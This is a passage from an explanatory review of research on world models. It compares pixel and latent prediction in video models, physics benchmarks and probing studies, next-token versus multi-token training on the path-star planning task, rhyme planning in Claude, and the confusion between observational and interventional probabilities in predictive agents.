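Generative models avoid the blur by learning a distribution over whole videos and sampling one video from it. An autoregressive video model does this the way a language model does, after a compressor has turned the video into tokens from a finite vocabulary. Once the sampled tokens put the ball on the left, the probabilities of later tokens depend on that choice, so a second ball shouldn't appear on the right.

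Most video generators use diffusion instead, according to *PVBench* (2026). In training, a program adds random noise to a video, from a little to enough to hide everything, and the network learns to recover the original. To generate a video, software starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, running the network at each step.

This training also uses squared error, but the results are sharp because the software moves only a small step towards the network's estimate before running it again with less noise. Suppose the ball's final position is −1 (left) or +1 (right), and the network sees only x, which is this position plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Its best estimate of the position is tanh(x/σ²). If x is 0.5 and σ is 3, the estimate is 0.06, almost exactly the blurred average. Once σ has fallen to 0.5, the same x gives an estimate of 0.96, which is clearly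 on the right. The random noise determines whether the predicted ball ends up on the left or the right.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a typical design. One network compresses the video, and a transformer removes noise from the compressed version, processing patches from every frame at once. To continue an existing video, the transformer also receives the opening frames and a mask that identifies them. The transformer works on compressed video, but this isn't latent prediction, because the compressed version must keep details such as leaves so that a decoder can restore the picture.

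### Effort spent on leaves

LeCun argues that predicting such details wastes a network's capacity, because the network can't predict them well and rarely needs them. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. If an autoencoder has linear layers and can keep only k numbers per image, it minimises squared error by keeping the k patterns along which the images vary most. In photographs, these are mostly broad differences between light and dark areas. The finer patterns that distinguish one object from another contribute little to the error, so the network learns them last.

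Training a network to predict pixels can give small objects very little weight. A ball that covers 100 pixels of a 128 by 128 frame takes up 0.6% of the picture. If the ball is white and the background is black, leaving it out adds about 0.006 to the average squared error on a 0 to 1 brightness scale, the same as getting every pixel's brightness wrong by 8% of the full range. A network can therefore reduce its error as much by predicting the background slightly better as by tracking the only moving object.

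Balestriero and LeCun tested the idea on small photographs of everyday objects. A classifier given only the highest-variance patterns, which made up 90% of the pixel variance, identified the object correctly 45% of the time. One given only the lowest-variance patterns, which made up 20%, was correct 55% of the time. They also proved that hiding parts of the image can help a network learn useful features, while adding Gaussian noise doesn't. The result concerns object recognition in still images, so it is only indirect evidence about motion. It also predicts that reconstruction will learn these features slowly rather than never.

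### Predicting a representation

JEPA, the form of latent prediction that LeCun favours, is free to ignore the leaves. V-JEPA, Meta's version for video, consists of two encoders and a predictor. The context encoder turns the visible parts of a video into a representation, and the target encoder produces the representation of the hidden parts. The predictor tries to work out the latter from the former. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, give the loss as

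‖p(f(visible)) − f̄(hidden)‖₁,

where f is the context encoder, f̄ the target encoder and p the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

If the encoders leave out the positions of the leaves, the predictor no longer has to guess them and the loss falls. By the same logic, the encoders could leave out everything, which is the collapse described earlier. V-JEPA's protection against this is that training doesn't adjust the target encoder to reduce the loss. Its weights θ̄ instead follow those of the context encoder, θ, after every step:

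new θ̄ = α × old θ̄ + (1 − α) × θ.

With α close to 1, the target encoder is a slow-moving average of recent context encoders, so training can't directly make the targets easier to predict. But a constant output would still be a perfect solution, so collapse remains possible, though the method makes it unlikely in practice.

Latent prediction doesn't fully solve the problem of the bouncing ball either. If the representation includes the ball's direction, a predictor given only the start of the video can't determine it and has to output a compromise. The encoders can remove this error by leaving out the direction, but someone may need to know it. V-JEPA's training, however, hides regions of the picture instead of just the future, and the visible regions may show where the ball went. This favours encoders that represent the direction. LeCun's general design also gives the predictor an extra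 input for choosing among possible futures, but the loss above doesn't include that input.

Predicting pixels also has advantages. The target is fixed, so a network can't reduce its loss by changing what it has to predict. People can also look at the prediction and see what is wrong with it. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that JEPA gives up this visual check. Pixel targets also keep small details that can sometimes decide what happens. Kang and colleagues show a ball falling towards a gap about as wide as the ball, where a difference of one pixel determines whether it gets through. Their generator got this wrong despite predicting the full picture, but an encoder that had dropped the detail would have no chance of getting it right.

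### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In an early systematic test of video generators, Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured shapes. In the simplest task, a ball crossed the screen at constant speed. The model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames.

For speeds and sizes within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos, only slightly above the measurement software's own error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside that range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

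The mistakes suggest that the models imitated similar training videos. In one experiment, the balls in the training videos moved at speeds of either 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. When a ball started at a speed between these ranges, the model tended to change its speed to fall within one of them. Narrowing the gap between the ranges largely fixed the problem. Models trained only on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Models trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests.

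These failures are striking because the models only had to keep the shapes moving at the speed already shown. But training didn't penalise them for breaking this rule at speeds absent from the training data. The models were also small and trained only on simple shapes, so we can't infer from the experiment how a large generator trained on varied film would behave.

Video models did much better at combining familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues made videos of a red ball and four other objects falling and colliding. The four were chosen from eight kinds, which gives 70 combinations. For combinations not seen in training, people judged 67% of the generated videos physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also grew, from 600,000 to 6 million. But for combinations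 seen in training, the share judged implausible stayed at 2% to 3%, so the variety of combinations probably mattered more than the number of videos.

### Filmed experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested video generators on real events. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 experiments twice each, from three angles. In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck in the way. Models received either one frame or up to three seconds of video, usually with a description of the scene, and generated the next five seconds.

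The score combines four comparisons with the real recording: where things move, where and when they move, how much they move in each place, and how far the pixels differ. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the recording as well as a second take of the same experiment does. The best of eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0. Yet Sora's videos were the hardest for Gemini 1.5 Pro to tell from real ones. Given one of each, it identified the generated video 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

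Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score. But with only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora alone shows that realistic video can contain bad physics, although Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles.

The score measures how closely a generated video matches one recording, which isn't quite the same as whether it obeys physical laws. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so a generator given only one may produce a physically possible future that differs from the recorded one. VideoPoet scored 20.3 given one frame and 29.5 given several. Part of a low score can therefore come from missing information rather than a poor model of physics.

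*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent video models, including Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, as markedly more capable than those in the original test. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found flaws in the benchmark itself. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The researchers corrected these problems, rewrote the prompts to suit each model and changed the scoring.

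Five of the six newer generators tested scored higher on the revised benchmark. Wan 2.2, which had been first, fell to third behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5. Cosmos3-N came fourth, Sora 2 fifth and P-Video last. Sora 2 gained the most, largely because better prompts stopped unwanted camera movement. It also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so results for a single product can quickly become outdated. Corrections to the test can change which generator ranks first, so small differences in score aren't good evidence that one models physics better than another.

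Text prompts also make it harder to tell what a model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple in a generated video may fall because the prompt describes it falling, not because the model has learned how apples behave. Physics-IQ reduces this problem by describing the setup but not the outcome. The survey *World Models* concludes that generators have learned regularities, such as that liquids flow and rigid bodies collide, but that nothing ensures that their output follows physical laws.

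### Surprise at impossible events

V-JEPA can't be tested on Physics-IQ because it doesn't generate pictures. Garrido and colleagues instead borrowed a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that were alike except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model predicted the representation of the coming frames from the earlier ones, and the researchers used its prediction error to measure surprise. It passed if the error was higher for the impossible video.

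V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing would give 50%. On a private IntPhys test set, it did at least as well as people recruited online. It was good at detecting that objects had vanished or changed shape, but no better than untrained networks at judging collisions. These figures are favourable because they use the context length at which each model scored best.

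VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues take this as support for predicting representations, as V-JEPA does. But the two models were trained on different videos, and the test favours V-JEPA. When a small ball disappears, only a small fraction of the pixels change, so errors in texture and shading can easily hide its effect on VideoMAE-v2's total error. The encoder could have detected the disappearance even if the total error didn't reflect it.

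### Physics inside the encoders

Probing is one way to check this. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, using labelled pairs from IntPhys. V-JEPA 2 is a larger successor to V-JEPA, and *V-JEPA 2* (2025) also adapts it for planning with robots. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2's encoder, the probes' accuracy rose sharply from around 50% to between 85% and 95%, then peaked in the middle layers and declined.

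The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise. A network trained to predict pixels can therefore contain the information needed to detect impossible events, even though its prediction error barely reveals them. The smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 didn't show the rise reliably, while all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 did.

Joseph and colleagues also used simulated videos of a moving ball to study how V-JEPA 2 represents motion. A probe could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. The activations that revealed the direction had almost no overlap with those that distinguished possible from impossible videos. The researchers conclude that the network has separate representations for separate tasks. A physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates how objects move, would instead store the direction once and use it for every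 purpose.

The researchers found some evidence that both tasks share a mechanism. Some parts of the layers where direction first appears combine information from nearby places and moments. When the researchers suppressed the combining of information between nearby moments, accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 34% to 30%. They could also change the direction a probe detected, but only by changing dozens of components of the activations together. This edit is weaker evidence than the ones in Othello-GPT, because they checked the probe's output and not whether V-JEPA 2 predicted a different future.

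### Target, data or scale

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) applied the same probes to both kinds of encoder and to a diffusion model, LTX-Video. Each scene in the IntPhys2 benchmark has two possible and two impossible clips, and a probe passes only if it rates both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. On Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a probe must label both of two similar videos correctly. Random guessing would score about 17% on IntPhys2 and 25% on MVP. The table gives results for a linear probe and for an attentive probe, a small transformer that can compare different moments in the video.

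| Model | Training target | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | representations | 48% | 65% | 48% | 95% |
| V-JEPA 2 | representations | 39% | 66% | 48% | 94% |
| VideoMAE | pixels | 31% | 74% | 36% | 92% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | pixels | 51% | 59% | 36% | 90% |
| LTX-Video | video without noise | 50% | 48% | 50% | 83% |

Neither predicting pixels nor predicting representations gives consistently better results. VideoMAE has the highest score on IntPhys2, but its lead over V-JEPA 2 is only about four of the 51 scenes in the test set. When Punzo and colleagues compared encoders of the same size, V-JEPA was significantly better than VideoMAE on MVP but not on IntPhys2. LTX-Video did worst with the attentive probe and about as well as any other model with the linear one. The attentive probe is powerful enough to compute part of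 the answer itself, so a high score with it doesn't show that the information was ready for use.

Larger models weren't consistently better either. Garrido and colleagues found that bigger V-JEPA encoders tended to do better on IntPhys, but one with only 115 million parameters still scored over 85%. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a larger model was better at new combinations of objects but not at unfamiliar speeds.

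The choice of training videos had a much larger effect. Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA on separate collections of video without changing what it had to predict. Training on short clips of people handling objects left it close to chance on IntPhys, while training on instructional videos, such as cooking lessons, gave the best results. The instructional collection was also much larger, which could explain part of the difference. But V-JEPA still scored over 70% on every property they tested when it was trained on only 128 hours of instructional video.

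Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting representations in general, because it also worked when they hid parts of the video in other ways. But their result with the clips of people handling objects shows that predicting representations isn't enough without suitable data. We don't yet know whether it works better than predicting pixels when the data are the same, because the comparisons by Garrido, Joseph and Punzo all used models whose training data differed. To find out, researchers would have to train two encoders of the same size on the same videos, one to predict pixels and the other to predict representations, and give both the same physics tests.

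## Next-token training on problems that need planning

The choice of training target may matter for text as well as for video. Critics of next-token prediction argue that it leaves language models unable to plan, both because of how a trained model generates text and because of limits on what a model can learn during training. People often confuse these two reasons.

### Errors that build up during generation

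If every token that a language model generates has a probability of 0.01 of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

LeCun has made this argument in lectures. In his version, ε is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. He concludes that such models can't be reliable over long answers.

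The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose a model gets 10% of tokens wrong in one tenth of its answers, because those questions are hard, and makes no errors in the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.01, but only about 10% of its 200-token answers contain an error. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, by leading to a situation that never occurred in training. For example, the taxi network trained on shortest paths failed after nearly every detour.

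Many unexpected tokens also do no harm, such as "big" in place of "large". If only one in 20 of them spoils the answer, ε is 0.0005 and the chance of spoiling a 200-token answer is about 10%. We therefore can't estimate ε from how often a model's tokens differ from a reference text. This doesn't refute LeCun's formula, because his definition of ε already leaves out harmless tokens.

The formula also treats every mistake as permanent, but a model can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a model writes an answer in 10 steps of 20 tokens and checks each step before going on. With an error rate of 0.01 per token, 18% of steps contain an error. If the checks caught every error, the model could reach a correct answer with about 22% more text. Real checks miss some errors, and these still accumulate. For an even chance of writing 20,000 tokens without an uncorrected error, a model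 can leave only about one token in 29,000 wrong.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the argument assumes training has produced a model that is right about nearly every next token. Such a model may have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out, and software that checks and backtracks could then recover the plan. They designed a task on which training doesn't produce a model that accurate.

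### One choice, then a path to follow

The path-star task uses a graph in which several arms extend from a central node. A model receives the edges in random order, along with the central node and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the arms are 12 → 31 → 7 → 54 and 12 → 45 → 20 → 68, and the goal is 54, the right answer is 12, 31, 7, 54.

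The task is easy if we work backwards from the goal. The only edge into 54 comes from 7, and the only edge into 7 comes from 31. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it needs to do this search before it writes 31.

Teacher forcing, the standard way to train a language model, supplies the correct earlier tokens as input for each prediction. For this path, it creates three problems that differ greatly in difficulty.

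| Path revealed so far | Correct next node | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 31 | find the arm that ends at 54 |
| 12, 31 | 7 | look up the edge that starts at 31 |
| 12, 31, 7 | 54 | look up the edge that starts at 7 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. A model learns this lookup quickly. Its loss on the later nodes then falls to almost zero, so they have almost no further effect on its weights. After that, only the loss on the first node can train the model to search back from the goal. Longer arms only add more nodes that the model can predict by lookup.

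Learning to predict a single node provides little guidance during training, because the model gets the node right only if every stage of the search works. If a network could perform any of 10 operations at each of five stages, only one of the 100,000 combinations would solve the task, and a network with four correct stages would do no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning takes exponential time under assumptions like these. They note that the assumptions fail if the network tends to reuse the same operation at every stage, since it then has far fewer combinations to try.

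A model that has learned only the lookup gives each arm the same probability. When it generates a path, it picks an arm at random and follows it without mistakes. With d arms, it reaches the goal once in d attempts on average.

### Results with three networks

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer called GPT-Mini, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, each on 200,000 graphs of one shape, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. In a second version, the models wrote the path backwards from the goal. In a third, called teacherless training, dummy tokens replaced the revealed nodes, so the models had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. The table gives the share of paths that were completely correct.

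| Graph | Network | Standard | Path reversed | Revealed nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5-node paths | GPT-Mini | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| | GPT-2 Large | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| | Mamba | 49% | 99% | 0% |
| 5 arms, 5-node paths | GPT-Mini | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-2 Large | 19% | 100% | 99% |
| | Mamba | 20% | 99% | 0% |
| 2 arms, 20-node paths | GPT-Mini | 49% | 100% | 0% |
| | GPT-2 Large | 49% | 100% | 0% |
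| | Mamba | 49% | 96% | 0% |

After standard training, all three networks could only guess among the arms. Mamba failed even though its fixed-size memory encourages summarising the past more than a transformer's design does. Reversing the path worked because each step back from the goal is a simple lookup.

Removing the revealed nodes worked for some networks, but most couldn't fit the training graphs without them. The networks that succeeded had to find the entire path before writing the first node. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the network learned to work backwards.

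To check that the networks were using the lookup, the researchers started them on a random arm. On graphs with up to 10 arms, the networks followed that arm to the end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. GPT-Mini also completed 40-node paths almost perfectly when given the right first node, so accumulated errors can't explain the failure.

Learning the lookup doesn't seem to damage the network's ability to learn the first node either. When GPT-2 Large was trained to predict only that node, without the rest of the path, it still did no better than guessing. The first node is hard to learn by itself, and the lookup prevents training on the later nodes from helping. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) repeated both experiments with 2 million graphs for each number of arms from two to five. All 11 training runs failed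 in every setting, while reversing the path always worked.

### Predicting further ahead

Multi-token prediction gives a network extra outputs that predict several future tokens from the same point. With k outputs, the loss at position t is

−(1/k) [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) + … + log pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁…xₜ)].

In the example, a model that has received only 12 has to predict both 31 and 7. It can't predict 7 by looking up the edge from 31, because it hasn't received 31. After training, the model can generate text one token at a time using only the first output.

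Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on graphs with two arms and five-node paths. With 500,000 training graphs, predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. More data didn't help the next-token model.

Huang and colleagues then analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on three-node paths, where the goal is the second node after the centre and the model can copy it from its input. Learning to copy the goal trains the first layer to attend to it, and the second layer can then learn to find the edge leading there. So the extra output teaches one stage of the backward search separately. The team found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms.

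Multi-token prediction also helped with 3-SAT, where a model chooses true or false values for variables so that a list of conditions holds. Accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

Hu and colleagues train the Belief State Transformer to predict both forwards from the beginning of a sequence and backwards from the end, so it is trained directly on the easy backward steps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that the model solved graphs with two arms and 10-node paths, and with five arms and five-node paths, but began to fail with seven arms and seven-node paths. The model also takes a lot of compute, because it uses two transformers and the number of pairs of beginnings and ends grows with the square of the sequence's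 length.

Next-latent prediction avoids most of this overhead. A small extra network takes the transformer's final-layer activations and the next token, and predicts the activations after that token. Training adds this network's error to the usual next-token loss. Shalizi and Shalizi's result about updatable summaries implies that the activations are a belief state if the token and activation predictions are both perfect.

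On a path-star graph, the activations at node 12 must therefore contain enough information to predict the rest of the path as its nodes arrive. Storing one arm takes less memory than storing all of them, which may be why the method encourages a network to find the right arm in advance. With 200,000 training examples, the method solved nearly all the graphs of all three shapes, but multi-token prediction did not. The method also raised accuracy on Countdown from 33% to 55% when the network was trained to predict activations only one step ahead.

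The gains on maps and ordinary text were smaller. For the Manhattan taxi routes, the researchers trained models on random walks and replaced 75% of turns with random ones. Models trained with next-latent or multi-token prediction completed 95% of these routes, compared with 85% for next-token prediction. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to at most 59.2% and made next-token predictions slightly worse. Multi-token prediction didn't improve the average. Most of these tests are multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence about long plans.

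Predicting several tokens can also teach a model false connections. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D that never occurred in the data.

They therefore combined multi-token prediction with latent targets. When the model predicts several tokens ahead, one extra loss pulls its representation towards the activations it has after reading the true intermediate tokens, and another pulls the representation towards the embedding of the token the model has to predict. On artificial street networks, the probability of certain illegal moves was 0.002% with next-token training, 0.013% when the model predicted four tokens, and 0.008% when it also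 had the latent targets.

In a test on Manhattan's shortest paths with 1% of turns replaced, the model trained on next-token prediction completed 69% of routes and the one trained on eight-token prediction completed 72%. Adding the latent targets gave 73%, but the one-point difference is within the sampling error of 1,000 trials. Vafa and colleagues' next-token model completed 99% in a similar test after training on random walks, so training on more varied routes seems to help far more than these changes to the training target.

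### Objective, optimisation or an unusual task

Guessing between two arms adds 1 bit of loss on the first node, while a correct prediction with full confidence adds none, so the next-token objective does favour the right solution. The first node also accounts for nearly all the loss that remains once the model has learned the lookup, unlike the culprit's name in a detective novel. The failure is in optimisation, because training doesn't find this solution even though it would lower the loss. The choice of objective still matters, since multi-token prediction makes the solution easier to find.

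Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, blames the design of the task, which requires only one decision and so gives a model no simpler versions of that decision to learn from. Frydenlund created simpler versions by masking revealed nodes during training or replacing them with random ones. If training hides 31, for example, the model has to find 7 by working back from 54, which is part of the search it needs for the first node. With this change, models that still predicted one token at a time learned the task on small graphs, though they struggled as the graphs grew.

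Without changes of this kind, Frydenlund's models failed even on graphs with nine nodes, despite getting new graphs throughout training, so lack of data can't be the whole explanation. In the earlier experiments, next-token training succeeded in every run when the input gave the goal first and listed each arm's edges in order. But Frydenlund later pointed out that a model could solve that version by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, so this success isn't good evidence of planning.

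Huang and colleagues tested a task with more decisions, a binary tree in which every node on the path has two branches. The model can no longer find the next node just by looking up the edge from the previous one, so each step teaches it something about finding the goal. Next-token training began to work, and it improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited.

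Changing the data can also help. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts future nodes into the training sequences as subgoals. With ordinary teacher forcing, the model can then learn to generate a subgoal before the path, which let it solve graphs with two arms and 10-node paths. Kitouni and colleagues also solved the task reliably, using masked prediction at varying masking rates. Like compositional training, this makes the model predict parts of a path without seeing the steps in between.

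These results show that next-token training can sometimes teach a model to look ahead, but they also support the claim that it can fail when a hard choice comes first and makes everything after it easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have this structure. For example, a double agent's betrayal early in a story makes sense only because of a secret that the author reveals later. A model that sees the betrayal and the secret can easily predict the explanation without learning to plan the secret before writing the betrayal. The researchers didn't test this, and their largest network was GPT-2 Large, so we don't know how often the problem affects modern language models trained on ordinary text.

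### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming poetry is a test of planning in ordinary language, because a poet has to choose words that lead to a suitable ending. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They built an approximate copy of the model out of more interpretable features, and traced how these features affected one another and the output.

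At the line break, before Claude had written the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Claude then wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this didn't rhyme. The edits changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, so Claude was using the chosen word to write the line.

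Teacher forcing could plausibly teach a model to plan rhymes. A model that predicts a line will end in "rabbit" can better predict earlier words such as "hunger" and "starving", so planning lowers its loss at several points in the line. In a path-star graph, the goal helps with only one prediction. Planning a rhyme can also lower the loss when the model narrows the ending to a few likely words without identifying the one the poet chose.

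But the researchers' copy of the model captures only part of what Claude computes, and they say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The plan also covered only a single line, and few words would both rhyme and make sense. Claude's later training may also have contributed to the ability. Repeating the experiment on the same model before that training would help settle this.

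## Predicting observations and predicting the effects of actions

When Claude chose a rhyme in advance, its choice affected only the words of a poem. A system that drives a car has to choose actions by their effects on the world, and the probabilities it needs for this can differ from the ones that best predict a record of someone else's driving.

### Seeing a driver brake and choosing to brake

Suppose a pedestrian is in the road 10% of the time. A driver brakes in 95% of these cases and in 5% of the others. The driving log records the braking and then whether there was a pedestrian, but not what the driver saw. Out of 1,000 cases, we would expect these numbers:

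| | Driver brakes | Driver doesn't brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No pedestrian | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

A predictor trained on the log correctly learns that when the driver brakes, the probability that a pedestrian is present is 95/140, or about 0.68. But if someone decides to brake without looking at the road, the probability that a pedestrian is present is still 0.10, because braking doesn't put anyone in front of the car.

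The 0.68 is an observational probability, written P(pedestrian | brake), which describes the cases where braking happened to occur. The 0.10 is an interventional probability, written P(pedestrian | do(brake)), where "do" means that someone sets the action regardless of its usual causes.

Planning requires interventional probabilities, and using observational ones instead can be dangerous. Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian always causes a collision, and that braking is worthwhile only if the risk of a collision without it is above 2%. In the log, collisions follow only 5 of the 860 decisions not to brake, or 0.6%, because the driver usually braked when there was a pedestrian. A planner that relied on this figure would never brake, and would hit a pedestrian 10% of the time.

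More data wouldn't correct this, because 0.68 is the correct value of the probability the predictor is trained to estimate. Treating the action as a separate input doesn't help either, if the history still leaves out what the driver saw. Zhu points out that three useful predictions come from one joint distribution over actions and observations. A policy predicts the action, a forward model predicts what follows it, and an inverse model predicts which action went with an observed change. In the log these probabilities are 0.14 for braking, 0.68 for a pedestrian given braking, and 0.95 for braking given a pedestrian, and all three describe the driver who produced the log.

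We can't work out from the table alone that 0.10 is the right interventional probability, because we also need to know what causes what. In another town, pedestrians might wait at the kerb and step out when a car slows down. The table for that town could be exactly the same, but braking there would raise the probability of a pedestrian in the road to 0.68.

Better data can remove the problem. If the log included the driver's view of the road, the predictor could learn nothing more about pedestrians from the braking. If the driver braked at random, the observational probability would also be 0.10. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) trains transformers on random walks through planning problems in STRIPS, a formal language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. The walks also indicate which actions were possible. Besides adding variety to the data,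 random actions have the advantage of containing no clues about hidden facts.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, studied what happens when a model trained to predict an expert's actions starts to choose actions itself. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained only on the expert's choices and their results learns to predict that opening either box leads to a prize.

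This is correct as long as the expert chooses the box. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, though the true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. A model watching the expert should update its beliefs by

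P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a),

but a model that chose the action itself should use

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The missing factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were true. It must be omitted because the model chose a without access to θ.

A second example shows how persistent the delusion can be. A gambling machine has five arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts out giving each arm an equal chance of being the best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as its own action, the probability that arm 3 is the best falls from 1/5 to 1/13. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 1/3, because an expert's choice is stronger evidence for an arm than one loss is against it.

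Ortega and colleagues show three 20-pull runs for each method. The model that treated its pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs. In one of those, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won five times. With the corrected method, the model ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the mistake can continue because each losing pull doubles the odds of the chosen arm against any other.

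A similar mistake might explain why the taxi network trained on routes with traffic did worst with detours. It could have treated a random turn as information about which streets were slow, but Vafa and colleagues didn't test this.

A language model's actions are the tokens it generates. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason to, so text that names Maxwell is good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. If the model treats its own guess as evidence in the same way, it will then write as if the guess were true.

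A self-delusion, unlike the errors in LeCun's argument, can occur even if the model predicts its training data perfectly, so a larger model or more of the same data won't remove it.

Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training. The model chooses an action, which stays in its history, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Because the actions in the history are now the model's own uninformed choices, the model learns not to treat them as clues to the hidden fact.

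A fixed set of recordings doesn't allow this. If the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what was in box 2. The expert may have opened box 2 in another recording, but the prize may have been in a different place than in the first. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, though they expect the effect to be negligible if the observations reveal most of the hidden information.

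### Retraining on the results of a model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues argue that a model can also correct its delusions by training on what happens after its own actions. In the box example, half of its choices would lead to a frog, so it would learn the right probability. This requires a world that supplies the results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output is added to its training text without being checked against such results, training on it will only reinforce the model's mistakes.

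Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure that involves no hidden facts about the world. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model asked to play like a winner will start with a heart two thirds of the time.

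But if this model starts with a diamond, it always plays two more and wins, because every winner who started with a diamond played two more. Starting with a diamond is therefore the better choice for the model, though not for the random players it learned from. The model chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest.

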